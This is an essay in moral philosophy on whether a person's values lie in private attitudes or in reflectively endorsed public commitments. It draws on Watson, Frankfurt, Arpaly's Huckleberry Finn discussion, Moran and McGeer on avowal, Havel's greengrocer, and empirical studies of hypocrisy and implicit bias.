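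He contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will make the most fulfilling life for him, but he still sees some good in sex and counts giving it up as a loss. The other thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and for him abstinence is no loss. The manager could resemble either man. He might think that easy company at work is a good thing and be sorry to go without it. In that case he values both easy company and fairness, and his pull toward people like himself reflects the lesser value. Or he might think that a candidate's old school should count for nothing, and wish the pull would go away. Someone who knows only that he overrides the pull can't tell which is true.

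Watson distinguishes valuing from merely desiring by where the motivation comes from. A person may want to eat because he is hungry or because he wants to be well nourished. Either way he wants the same thing, but hunger arises whether or not he thinks eating is a good idea, while the wish to be well nourished comes from a judgment about what is good for him. Watson traces this idea to Plato, who thought that reason supplies motives of its own, and contrasts it with Hume's view that reason only works out how to get what a person already wants.

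Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that he, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, "articulates as definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". The cool moment matters because a desire can affect a person's judgment while it lasts. An angry parent may think at breakfast that screaming at a child would teach the child something, and by ten o'clock think this was nonsense. Watson concedes that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good life, but he thinks that everyone has long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend.

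### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt had drawn the distinction differently in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a paper about personhood and free will whose ideas other philosophers later applied to valuing. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt gives most weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. Watson illustrates the difference with a man who is curious about addiction and wants to feel a craving for heroin, but may not want to act on it.

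Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to prevail. Because he sides with that desire, he can say without contradiction that the craving moves him against his will. Frankfurt calls someone who has no such second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may have the same two conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them prevails.

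David Lewis turned the idea into an explicit account of valuing in his paper in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. He described a thoughtful addict who desires his euphoric daze and hates himself for desiring it. The addict doesn't desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he would like to desire it. By Lewis's definition, he values sobriety and not the daze he desires.

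The definition needs some restriction. A clerk who learns that the chairman promotes only opera lovers may want to want to go to the opera, but he still values promotion, not opera. Presumably the second-order desire has to be for the sake of the thing itself.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999, a reprint) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A person's valuing something therefore doesn't make it valuable. The addict can be wrong about whether sobriety is worth having, but not in the way he might be wrong about a date, because the answer depends on how people like him would respond under those conditions.

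### Judgments and emotions

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that to value something is to believe it is good. He held that to believe an act is desirable is to believe one would want to do it if fully rational. On this view, a person can be mistaken about what is worth doing, as with any other belief.

This account has to explain how a belief can motivate action. In the 1989 symposium, Smith pointed out that people who deliberate judge their options in order to choose among them, which would be impossible if someone could coherently think an option desirable and then ask why he should care. Michael Stocker had objected that a tired or despairing person may see all the good he could do and have no desire to do it. Smith accepted that this happens, but said that someone who judges an act desirable will have some motive to do it unless he is irrational. On his view, a person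 whose despair stops this judgment from producing a desire is irrational in that respect.

Smith also distinguishes recognizing a norm from embracing it. A person may know that etiquette requires him to answer a third-person letter in the third person, yet have no wish to comply. The manager could likewise recite every clause of the firm's promotion code, but that would show only that he recognizes the code. To embrace it, he has to want to promote people as it requires.

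In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier answer to the question of what, if anything, makes a person's most basic desires open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency. The claim that valuing is a kind of belief may still hold, but it is less clear what the belief is about.

In the opening essay of his collection *Equality and Tradition*, Samuel Scheffler treats valuing as a distinct attitude that involves emotional vulnerability, which he thinks is missing from wanting, wanting to want and believing good. Someone who values a thing believes that it is good and sees reasons for action in it, but he is also liable to feel a range of emotions about how it fares, and he regards those emotions as fitting. If the manager values fair promotion in this sense, he will be uneasy when a good candidate loses out, angry when a colleague fixes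 a shortlist, and ashamed when he finds that he has favored a friend. He could believe that fairness is good without being open to any of these emotions, just as people grant that chess is worthwhile and never think about it again.

Conversely, Kubala (2017) argues in *Valuing and believing valuable* that people can value things that they neither believe to be bad nor rank as valuable on any impersonal scale. A supporter of a small football club may value it in this way, without supposing that it is better than other clubs. The manager's fondness for people from his old school might be another example, since he needn't think them better company than anyone else to care about them. If so, his private attitude reveals something he values that an account based purely on judgment would miss, although it shows whom he cares about and not whom he should promote.

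### Four combinations

To endorse an attitude is to approve of it after thinking it over. A person may or may not endorse an attitude, whether he keeps it private or upholds it in public.

| | Endorsed on reflection | Not endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Private attitude** | A dissident's contempt for the country's leaders, which he hides but stands by | The manager's pull toward people like himself, which he is ashamed of |
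| **Public commitment** | The manager's promotion rule, which he would support with nobody watching | The dissident's support for the leaders, whom he cheers at a rally |

If values are what people endorse, the left-hand column lists them: one private attitude and one public commitment. The manager who is ashamed of his bias values what he says in public, but the cheering dissident does not value what he cheers. Both men publicly uphold something that conflicts with what they feel, so they look alike from outside.

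The argument for counting the manager's public commitment as his value is that valuing something takes approval as well as desire. The exhausted parent has an urge, but she doesn't value acting on it because she rejects the urge when she thinks about it. The manager rejects his pull in the same way. He approves of the promotion rule, however, and would still approve of it if nobody could reward or punish him, so the argument concludes that he values the rule.

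On this argument, the rule would be just as much the manager's value if he had never mentioned it to anyone. His approval of the rule is itself a private attitude, since he thinks it and would express it without pressure. A defender of the private side can therefore accept the conclusion and say that the manager has two private attitudes, one of which agrees with what he says in public. The dispute is then about which of them has the better claim to be his value, and the argument favors the one he holds after reflection. That step is open to several objections.

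### Why a second thought should outrank a first

Second-order desires are themselves desires, so Watson objects that adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. Suppose the manager wishes he weren't drawn to his own kind, but also finds this wish priggish and would like to be rid of it. This third-order desire supports the original pull, and he could form a desire about that one too. If each desire gets its authority from a higher one, none of them has any, because there is no highest desire. And if a desire can have authority without a higher one behind it, perhaps the original pull can too.

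Frankfurt anticipated the problem and replied that when someone identifies decisively with one of his desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson found this unhelpful. If being decisive only means refusing to go any higher, the stopping place is arbitrary, and if it means more than that, the desire's special status comes from the decision rather than from its place in the hierarchy. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith similarly objected to Lewis that any choice of level at which to locate valuing would be arbitrary.

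In later work Frankfurt compared the person who stops reflecting to someone checking a sum. Stopping after the second check is not arbitrary if he is confident that a third would give the same answer. But a sum has a right answer, and it is less clear what a person would be getting right when he settles on one of his desires. Frankfurt eventually suggested that it is enough to be satisfied, meaning that one has no inclination to change one's stance. Michael Bratman objected in 1996 that a person might lack that inclination because he was exhausted or depressed. He proposed that someone identifies with a desire when he decides to treat it as a reason in his practical thinking and is satisfied with that decision. The manager who covers the names on the files has decided not to treat the pull as a reason, even if he still feels it.

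Watson's solution is to drop the hierarchy of desires. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to act on. The answer gives them a reason to want to act on some desires rather than others. The manager asks who should get the job, and his disapproval of the pull follows from his answer, so he needs no series of higher-order desires to ground it. Watson adds that a person can reject some of his principles only by relying on others he holds. A person who stepped back from all of them at once would have no point of view from which to judge anything, which is why his evaluations have authority over his desires.

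This is the better answer, but Watson came to doubt that it was complete. In a 1987 paper he allowed that someone may eagerly do what he doesn't think best, because it is fun or thrilling, and not regret it. A second manager might agree, if asked, that fair promotion would be better, yet cheerfully fill his department with old friends. He thinks well of the rule but doesn't take it as his own guide. To value the rule, a person has to do both, as the ashamed manager does.

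### Endorsement that pressure has produced

Pressure can affect what people approve of as well as what they want. Kristinsson (2007), in *Authenticity, Identity, and Fidelity to Self*, discusses a character described by David Velleman who laughs at what he thinks he ought to find amusing and shows concern for what he thinks he ought to care about. Kristinsson observes that such a person can easily have second-order desires. She may want to want whatever other people approve of, and judge all her other desires by that standard. She may even be able to explain why she finds the role of an obedient conformist worthwhile. If the manager were like this, he would endorse the promotion rule on reflection, and might endorse the opposite rule as soon as the firm appointed a new director.

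An endorsement theorist can reply that this manager values approval, and that the promotion rule is only his current means of getting it. This seems right, and it explains many of the worrying cases, including most of those in which people adjust their convictions to suit an employer. It doesn't help with someone whose upbringing formed his principles so thoroughly that he holds them for their own sake.

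Watson discusses people who feel the effects of their upbringing without agreeing with it. A man may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from his family, although he doesn't judge that he ought to stay. Another, taught that divorce is always wicked, still recoils from it when he sees no justification for staying married. Watson denies that these attitudes are values, even though people express them in moral language, because they persist independently of the person's judgment, as hunger does. But this applies only when the person's judgment disagrees with his upbringing. If the second man's upbringing had shaped his judgment too, he would see a justification for never divorcing, and Watson's account would count his opposition to divorce among his values.

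*The Virtue of Authenticity* (2015) gives several reasons not to respond by looking for a part of the person that society hasn't touched. People learn from others what it is to be a person, and most of the identities that matter to them, such as parent, friend or citizen, depend on social conventions. Even if someone has a natural core, being authentic may involve giving up natural traits that he no longer identifies with.

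A more promising response is to apply Colburn's test to the endorsement as well as the desire, and ask whether the person would still endorse the desire after learning how he came to endorse it. The manager can know that his first boss drilled the promotion rule into him and still think it right. But some people would also keep their adaptive preferences after learning where they came from, and an endorsement theorist then has to count those preferences among their values.

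### Bias that a person disowns

Unlike the manager, who knows about his pull, people with an implicit bias may not know they have one, or may know only that research suggests they do. Psychologists use the term "implicit bias" for evaluations that unintentionally affect how people perceive and treat others, often contrary to their stated principles.

In a 2010 paper, Eric Schwitzgebel described Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely believes that the races are equally intelligent. But Black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when other students do. If she helps choose an office manager, the Black applicants won't seem the most able to her, even if they are. An endorsement theorist would say that Juliet values equality but has a bias. A critic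 will ask in what sense she values equality if the bias decides how she treats people.

Watson says that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed evaluation in the appropriate circumstances, this would count against its being his. So Juliet's endorsement has to make some difference to what she does. She might mark essays without seeing the names, or reread the ones she marked down. If she learns about the bias and doesn't bother to do anything like this, her claim to value equality is much weaker.

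Schwitzgebel would probably go further. He argues in *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) that to value one thing over another is to live in a particular way, with characteristic patterns of action, experience and thought. If aliens lived that way with respect to gold and molybdenum, we could rightly say that they valued gold more, even if we knew almost nothing about how they worked inside. Desiring something and believing it good involve nearly the same patterns. Juliet shows only part of the pattern for valuing equality, so on this approach there may be no complete answer to what she values. The endorsement theorist gets a definite answer by giving most weight to what she says and does when she has time to think.

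The evidence about real people is less dramatic than the case of Juliet. The best-known measure of implicit bias, the Implicit Association Test, times how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. Frederick Oswald and colleagues reviewed the research in 2013 and found that scores predicted discriminatory behavior only weakly. Patrick Forscher and colleagues analyzed 492 studies in 2019 and found that procedures that shifted people's scores did not reliably shift their behavior. A score is therefore poor evidence that someone secretly values one group over another, and conduct is better evidence. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to American employers and reported in 2004 that those with white-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks than comparable ones with Black-sounding names. But their study can't show how many of the employers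 would have disowned this preference.

Denying that a bias is one of Juliet's values doesn't excuse it. The student she underrates has the same complaint whether or not the bias counts as a value. And once Juliet knows about the bias, the student can fairly blame her for leaving it unchecked, because she says she cares.

### Huckleberry Finn

In the cases so far, the attitude that the person endorses is also the more attractive one. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, it is the less attractive one. Huck is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft from the owner, and he has never seriously questioned it. As they get closer to the free states, his conscience torments him, and he sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is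 white or Black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board so that they keep away. Afterward he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

A simple endorsement theory implies that Huck values returning slaves to their owners, because he sincerely accepts that norm, would state it in public and in private, and disapproves of his own reluctance to follow it. His help for Jim is then a lapse, like the parent's scream, which is an unwelcome result. Jonathan Bennett, in a 1974 paper on Huck's conscience, described him as a boy whose sympathy wins out over a bad morality.

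In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves more credit than that, because his time with Jim has changed how he sees Jim. They have talked about hopes and fears much like Huck's own, and Huck has come to perceive Jim as a person, although he never forms a belief to that effect that he could state. His reluctance to hand Jim over is a response to the facts that make it wrong. He therefore acts for good moral reasons, without recognizing them as such, and deserves praise for it. Arpaly concludes more broadly that a person's considered judgment has no special claim to represent him, because people can be as wrong about their own reasons as about anything else.

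Arpaly also gives a less heroic example. Emily has always judged that she should do a doctorate in chemistry, but in graduate school she becomes restless and sad. The research doesn't use her talents, and she doesn't fit in with the other students. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself lazy. Arpaly thinks Emily's feelings were responding to good reasons that she had overlooked when deliberating, so quitting was more reasonable than staying.

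Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had set out an alternative in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). They reject theories that pick out one part of a person, such as his reflective judgments, as his real self. They propose that the better the attitudes behind an act fit into someone's whole personality, the more praise or blame he deserves for it. An attitude is well integrated if it is deep, that is, it has a strong and lasting influence on him, and doesn't conflict with other deep attitudes. Huck's regard for Jim is deep and connects with much else in his character. A sudden, isolated urge, like that of Watson's squash player, is poorly integrated, so this view too can deny that it reveals much about the man.

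Their subject is praise and blame, so a conclusion about what Huck values takes a further step. The step is tempting, especially on Scheffler's account. Huck is anxious for Jim, misses him when they are apart and is sick at the thought of betraying him. He doesn't believe that helping Jim is right, but he has most of the other elements of valuing someone.

The simplest reply for endorsement theorists is to accept the verdict and say that Huck did a good thing that went against his values. Those who find that hard to accept can compare the case of Heinrich Himmler, whom Bennett also discusses. Himmler told SS officers that mass killing was a terrible burden on them and that they had to overcome their natural feelings to carry it out. Nobody wants to say that Himmler really valued mercy because he sometimes felt a twinge of it. Readers approve of Huck's sympathy, and experiments suggest that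 people tend to see someone's real values in whatever they themselves approve of. But Arpaly and Schroeder can explain Himmler's case too, since his ideology was much better integrated into his character than his sympathy was.

Another reply is that Huck hasn't reflected enough. He absorbed the norm from everyone around him and has never asked whether one person can own another. If he imagined Jim's life fully, as Lewis's ideal conditions require, he would surely stop endorsing the norm. This is probably correct, but it changes the theory, because what Huck would endorse after much reflection is not what he endorses now. If hypothetical endorsement counts, we can no longer find out what somebody values by asking him in a cool moment, and two observers who disagree about slavery may also disagree about where his reflection would lead.

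The novel suggests a third reply. Late in the book Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, and for a moment he feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers Jim's kindness on the river, decides that he will go to hell, and tears up the letter. He still believes that helping Jim is wicked, but he has decided what to do and taken responsibility for it. If commitments are usually to courses of action, as Watson thinks, this one looks like Huck's own. Kristinsson explains that Frankfurt later located what is essential to a person in "volitional necessities", the things that someone can't bring himself to do even after judging that he has overwhelming reason to do them. By that standard, Huck's inability to betray Jim reveals who he is more clearly than his conscience does.

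Kristinsson reasonably doubts that being unable to change something about oneself makes it essential to who one is. Some people can't bring themselves to touch a spider, but that fear isn't essential to who they are. Still, the founder of the endorsement tradition came to hold that something a person cares about can override his considered judgment. It is plausible, then, that reflective endorsement is strong evidence of what someone values, and that it usually settles the question when it conflicts with a passing urge or a feeling the person wants to be rid of. It doesn't settle the question when it conflicts with a deep and lasting concern that the person has misdescribed to himself. The manager's case would look quite different if his attachment to his old friends were as deep as Huck's to Jim.

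### Which preferences deserve to be called true

Economists who advise governments face a version of this problem, because people's choices often depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one experiment, workers chose an apple or a chocolate bar to eat at noon a week later, and their choice depended on whether the researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon. Some economists respond by trying to "purify" preferences, that is, to work out what people would prefer if they didn't make such mistakes.

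*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2022) reviews the dispute that followed. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology, and that no psychological theory supports this. Daniel Hausman answered with the example of a woman who cares about her health but goes on sugar binges that she knows are bad for her and immediately regrets. He thinks anyone can see, without assuming an inner agent, that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. Beck supports him with a theory on which purified preferences are those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another.

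Consistency alone can't settle which attitude should change, though. The woman could also become consistent by ceasing to care about her health, and the manager by giving up on fairness. Hausman's example is convincing because the woman's regret shows which attitude she already endorses.

*What I Really, Really Want* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, defends the idea of true preferences in the debate over nudges, which steer people toward an option without forbidding the others. Critics claim that true preferences don't exist, that outsiders can't reliably know them, and that such preferences can't justify nudging anyone. The article replies that these objections make it hard to make sense of autonomy and authenticity. It argues that some of the preferences people already have are special, that satisfying them is good for the person, and that nudge designers should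 try to find out what they are, despite the difficulty. The focus on existing preferences is an advantage over purification because it concerns real people rather than the perfectly consistent choosers of economic theory.

The critics' claims about what people value and about knowledge need separate answers. The case of the exhausted parent is enough to cast doubt on the first, because her wish not to scream at her child plainly has a standing that her urge to scream lacks. The second is stronger. An official who saw only the woman's shopping, or only the manager's first instincts about a list of names, would misjudge either of them. He would need to know what they regret and what precautions they take unprompted.

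If the firm starts covering the names on every file, the procedure helps the manager who is ashamed of his bias do what he already wants to do. The same procedure constrains a colleague who recites the promotion rule only when someone from personnel is in the room. The firm can't justify it to him by appealing to his true preferences, so it would have to appeal to what it owes the candidates.

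## What a person does by declaring a value in public

People who declare a value may be reporting what they found by looking inward, but they can also be doing several other things, some of which don't depend on finding anything there. When the manager tells his team leaders that promotion goes to whoever does the best work, it is natural to hear him as reporting that he values fairness. If that were all he was doing, the only question would be whether the report is accurate.

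### Making up one's mind

Suppose a new employee once asked the manager what he looked for in the people he promoted, and he had never thought about it. He considered what the team needed and what its members deserved, and told her he would promote whoever did the best work. He had no settled view until she asked, and he formed one by answering her.

The philosopher Richard Moran's influential account of such answers, summarized in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. They answer a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state that already exists, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. The same words can express either kind of question. If the manager asks himself what he thinks of a candidate, he may try to recall his first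 impression, or he may go back to her file and make up his mind.

Someone who wonders whether he believes it will rain normally looks at the sky, not into himself. Moran calls the question about the belief "transparent" to the question about the weather, because the person answers the first by answering the second. Moran defines an avowal as an answer, reached this way, to a question about one's own attitude. The speaker needs no evidence about himself, and his answer has a special authority because he takes responsibility for what he thinks.

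Moran contrasts this with what a patient may learn in psychoanalysis. Evidence from her sessions convinces her that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her, but when she asks herself whether the parent did abandon her, she concludes that the parent did not. She can therefore report the anger but can't avow it. The manager's pull toward people like himself is similar. He could discover it by counting the former schoolmates he has favored, without ever thinking that a candidate's school is a merit, so he can report the pull but can't avow it as he can the promotion rule.

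Two things limit how far this supports the public commitment. First, Moran's avowals needn't be public, since a person can make up his mind silently. Second, transparency fits belief better than valuing. Once the manager has decided that it will rain, he believes it, but on Scheffler's account he can judge something worthwhile without valuing it. To avow a value, he has to decide what he will stand by as well as what is good, and announcing that decision is easier than carrying it out.

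### Living up to what one has said

Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop, and describes two ways the gambler can deceive himself. He can dismiss his long record of broken resolutions, as if deciding were enough. Or he can treat his own conduct as something to predict, telling his wife that she knows the odds of a relapse as well as he does. He is then no longer resolving to stop, though he sounds candid.

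For Moran, someone who reasons well to a conclusion about what to believe or want thereby believes or wants it, and has nothing further to do. McGeer disagrees in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, because believing or wanting something involves many dispositions to think, feel, speak and act, and a judgment doesn't bring them all into line at once. A trainee pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her sense of balance, and still need a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot to keep her doing so under stress.

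In Victoria McGeer's account, people must rely on what others say about their own minds to get along in everyday life, so they hold one another to what they say and learn to hold themselves to it too. If a person's words and deeds conflict, he can change what he does, or he can retract, apologize or explain. He has authority over his own mind because he can keep his words and deeds consistent. On this view, a declaration of value is partly a claim about the future that the speaker undertakes to make true.

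McGeer's best example comes from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The vicar Camden Farebrother loves Mary Garth, but he has spoken to her on behalf of his young friend Fred Vincy, whom she will marry only if he gives up his irresponsible ways. When Farebrother hears that Fred has gone back to gambling, he is tempted to say nothing and let Fred lose her. Instead he goes to Fred and admits the temptation, explaining that there is hardly a better way to hold himself to his better intention. His confession is accurate, but he also makes it to become the friend he had meant to be.

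Moran treats training, mental discipline and the help of friends as ways of producing an attitude in oneself from outside, so that the person remains passive toward it. By that standard, Farebrother's loyalty is somewhat second-rate, and so is the manager's fairness when he covers the names on the files. Some critics found Moran's account too intellectual, a charge he rejects in *Replies to Critics* (2007). McGeer has the stronger position in this dispute. Farebrother chose his method for the sake of an end he endorsed, and most people would admire him more for knowing that he needed it.

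She also shows that it can be a bad sign when reasoning moves a person without any struggle. Nicholas Bulstrode, the banker in the same novel, has judged all his conduct since youth by whether it serves God's cause, and he acts on his conclusions without hesitation. He could avow his devotion with complete conviction, yet he ends up a cheat and comes close to being a murderer. His need to be important has bent his reasoning, so he concludes that whatever he wants serves God, while he condemns the same conduct in other people.

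If people come to hold the values they declare, they can also come to hold values that others pressed them to declare. In Kelman's terms, a person can begin by complying with a norm and end by internalizing it. Colburn's question is then whether the person would still hold the value after learning how he acquired it. Farebrother's loyalty would pass this test, since he arranged the pressure himself.

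### Belonging, respect and taking a stand

A person who declares a value in public can also let others know what to expect from him, even if the declaration adds nothing to what he already thinks.

Declaring a value in public is sometimes mainly a way of expressing membership. When people recite a creed, sing a union song or applaud the founder's principles at a company dinner, they show that they belong and intend to stay. Two worshippers may understand a line of the creed differently, and a third may doubt it, while all three sincerely declare themselves members of the same church. Their words are good evidence that they value the church but weaker evidence of what they think about each doctrine.

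A declaration can also express respect for the people a norm protects. When the manager tells a roomful of candidates that their schools won't count, he acknowledges their claim to fair treatment and invites them to rely on it. They gain nothing from a belief in fairness that he keeps to himself. His private pull toward certain schools doesn't make the respect he expresses false, as long as he means to honor their claim. If anything, a candidate who knew about that pull would have more reason to want the declaration.

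Finally, a speaker may be taking a stand. In *Standing for Something*, Cheshire Calhoun (1995) considers three familiar accounts of integrity: unifying the parts of oneself, staying true to the commitments that make one who one is, and keeping one's hands clean of evil. She objects that each reduces integrity to something else and makes it only a matter of a person's relation to herself. She thinks integrity is also a social virtue, which consists in standing before others for what, in one's best judgment, is worth doing. People are trying to work out together how to live, and they need one another's honest judgments to do it. If the manager keeps quiet when the director proposes to promote his own nephew, then on this account the manager fails his colleagues as well as himself.

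Weithman (1995), reviewing Calhoun's essay, asks who belongs to this community. Calhoun's examples include Luther and Galileo, whose judgments still matter centuries later, but most people would have to be very self-important to act as if theirs mattered as much. If a woman reads someone else's diary undetected, her judgment about doing so may matter only to her, and it is unclear how a social account of integrity would apply. Her case suggests that holding a value involves more than taking a stand before others, since she can betray one when she is alone.

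Paul Weithman also thinks that standing by one's judgment is a virtue only if the judgment is true, so a conscientious Nazi does not display integrity. In *Integrity, Commitment, and a Coherent Self*, von Eschenbach (2012) puts much less weight on the content of a person's commitments. He imagines two politicians, one deeply committed to legalizing euthanasia and the other to preventing it, and sees no reason to deny that both have integrity. Acting against his own principles, in public or in private, would count against either politician. This standard is better suited to deciding what a person values, because the Nazi's conviction is still his own even though it is vile.

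### Politeness and ritual

Kant says in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798) that the more civilized people are, the more they are actors. They make a public show of affection, respect and modesty, which deceives nobody because everyone understands that it isn't heartfelt. Kant approves of this because he thinks people who play these parts for long enough gradually acquire the virtues they imitate. He compares such courtesies to small change. Only a child mistakes it for gold, but it is better than no money and can eventually be exchanged for gold.

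Kant had been warier in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He allows that people's habit of seeming better than they are helps to lift them out of crudeness, but says they must fight the habit once they have developed genuine principles, or it will corrupt their hearts. The two passages are consistent if the pretense is useful for acquiring a virtue and harmful as a substitute for one. Kant offers no evidence for how often pretended virtue becomes real, and some courteous people stay cold all their lives. Jon Elster makes the related claim that hypocrisy can have a civilizing force in public debate.

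*Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008), by Adam Seligman, Robert Weller, Michael Puett and Bennett Simon, goes further and argues that a ritual can work without any change of heart. A person who says "please" when asking for the salt speaks as if the other diner were free to refuse, although both know he or she won't. By speaking this way, they treat each other as people whose agreement matters. Confucius similarly advised sacrificing to the spirits as if they were present. Seligman and his colleagues contrast this "as if" with the modern ideal of sincerity. They think ritual is better suited to a world that never matches people's ideals, and that participants have to keep repeating it because the world never does.

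Suppose the manager opens every promotions meeting by reading the rule aloud. At the twentieth meeting he may feel nothing as he reads, but that matters little to the purpose of the practice, which is to have everyone treat one another as impartial judges for the next hour. The reading alone is poor evidence of his values. It would be better evidence if he kept it up after the firm stopped requiring it, or if he stopped a colleague who began to joke about a candidate's accent. A committee could also read the rule aloud and then unfairly promote the director's nephew, and the reading would only make the decision look fair.

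### When the words tell little about the speaker

In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech dissident Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about uniting the workers of the world. Headquarters sent the sign with the vegetables, and he displays it because he always has and could get into trouble if he didn't. By displaying it, he tells his superiors, and anyone who might inform on him, that he is obedient and wants to be left in peace.

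In "The Power of the Powerless," Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window to show obedience to the communist regime. Havel notes that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient. The lofty slogan lets him hide his fear and obedience from himself, since he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. The sign is lip service and passersby barely read it, but together with all the other signs it shows everyone what the authorities expect. A public declaration can therefore help uphold a regime in the name of a value without revealing whether the person making it holds that value.

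Polite silence is different because it isn't meant to fool anyone. In *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), Thomas Nagel imagines two writers meeting at a party after one has published an unfavorable review of the other's book. They talk about travel and real estate, and neither mentions the review. Nagel argues that such reticence isn't dishonest, because everyone knows the conventions. People who say how good it is to see someone aren't really declaring an attitude, so they aren't lying even if they secretly dislike the person.

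This defense covers the manager's silence about whose company he enjoys, because candidates don't expect him to tell them and his silence deceives nobody. It doesn't cover his statement of the rule, because candidates believe it and plan around it. If he didn't intend to follow the rule, saying that everyone knows managers talk this way would excuse him only if everyone did know.

A person may also state a view on behalf of a group. Margaret Gilbert argues in *On Social Facts* (1989) and later work that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to upholding it as a body. No member can cancel a joint commitment alone, and the others have a reason to rebuke a member who flatly contradicts the group's view, though she may say that she personally disagrees. On Gilbert's account, a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose that a committee adopts the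 promotion rule as a compromise, and one member, who would have preferred promotion by seniority, explains it to the staff. She is bound to present it as the committee's position, and she isn't being insincere when she does. Her explanation shows that she honors her agreements, but not that she values promotion by merit.

### Hypocrisy

The hypocrite is harder to classify than the greengrocer, because he often seems to care about what he professes. In *Hypocrisy*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013) start from the idea that hypocrites endorse principles, openly or by implication, that their behavior contradicts. They add that inconsistency isn't enough, since people also forget what they have endorsed, give in to temptation or face a conflict of values. Philosophers disagree about whether a hypocrite must intend to deceive, and the three researchers wanted to know what ordinary people think.

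Researchers gave short stories to 959 psychology students at a large university in the American Midwest and asked whether the person in each story had behaved hypocritically. The stories came in sets that varied one feature at a time. Each student read twelve stories, only one from each set, so the comparisons are between different students, with about 107 reading each version. One set varied how open the character was about his or her own conduct.

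| Story | Admits it | Doesn't mention it | Lies about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent who drank and smoked pot at 17 tells his son not to | 56.8% | 53.6% | 69.3% |
| A woman who has had premarital sex tells others that it is wrong | 72.7% | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| A man who regularly eats fast food tells others that people should eat only healthy food | 45.8% | 84.2% | 97.2% |
| A teacher who smokes tells students that smoking is unhealthy and addictive | 38.9% | 71.4% | 90.3% |

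Each percentage is the share of students who called the behavior hypocritical. Lying raised that share in every story, but many students also saw hypocrisy in people who had been entirely frank.

Other stories concerned weakness of will. A woman who had campaigned against drugs hurt her back badly, resisted painkillers for a time, then gave in once. Only 11.9 percent of the students called this hypocritical. The figure rose to 45.5 percent in a version where she became addicted, and to 91.8 percent in one where she had no injury and often took the pills because she liked how they made her feel. Students judged a single lapse much more harshly in a priest who preached against adultery, resisted a married woman's advances for months and then slept with her once. Of those who read his story, 83.2 percent called him a hypocrite, perhaps because his office required him to keep the rule.

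In one comparison, a student named John thinks that cheating on tests is wrong, but he cheats. When he had told nobody his view, 48.1 percent of participants called him a hypocrite. When he had announced it to his friends and classmates, 95.8 percent did. When he kept quiet but secretly looked down on other cheats, 91.2 percent did. Alicke and colleagues suggest that people object to an air of superiority, whether or not the person voices it.

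Conversely, only about a third of the students called a sexist employer a hypocrite for giving a woman a senior job to avoid accusations of sexism. His public act was better than his private attitude.

These results come from young people in one region who gave yes-or-no answers about briefly described characters, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. They assumed, without testing it, that people wouldn't condemn a dissident who mouthed the party line under threat. More importantly, they asked whether the characters were hypocrites, not what the characters valued. A student could condemn the priest while thinking he sincerely valued chastity.

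The priest probably does value it, since he resisted for months and ended the relationship at once. Dickens's Uriah Heep, who pretends to be humble while scheming for his employer's money and daughter, doesn't value humility at all. Both are hypocrites on a broad definition, so calling someone a hypocrite doesn't establish whether he lacks the value he professes or fails to live up to it.

Bulstrode and John fall between these two. Each applies a standard to everyone except himself. John may well want other people to be honest, if only because their cheating lowers his marks, but he hasn't accepted honesty as a standard for his own conduct. Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, which Alicke and colleagues describe, suggest this is common. Participants assigned one pleasant and one unpleasant task between themselves and another person. Nearly all agreed that flipping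 a coin was the fair way to do it, but only about half flipped one, and 80 to 90 percent of those who did gave themselves the pleasant task. They weren't lying about what was fair, but many seem to have wanted to appear fair, perhaps to themselves as well, without giving up the better task.

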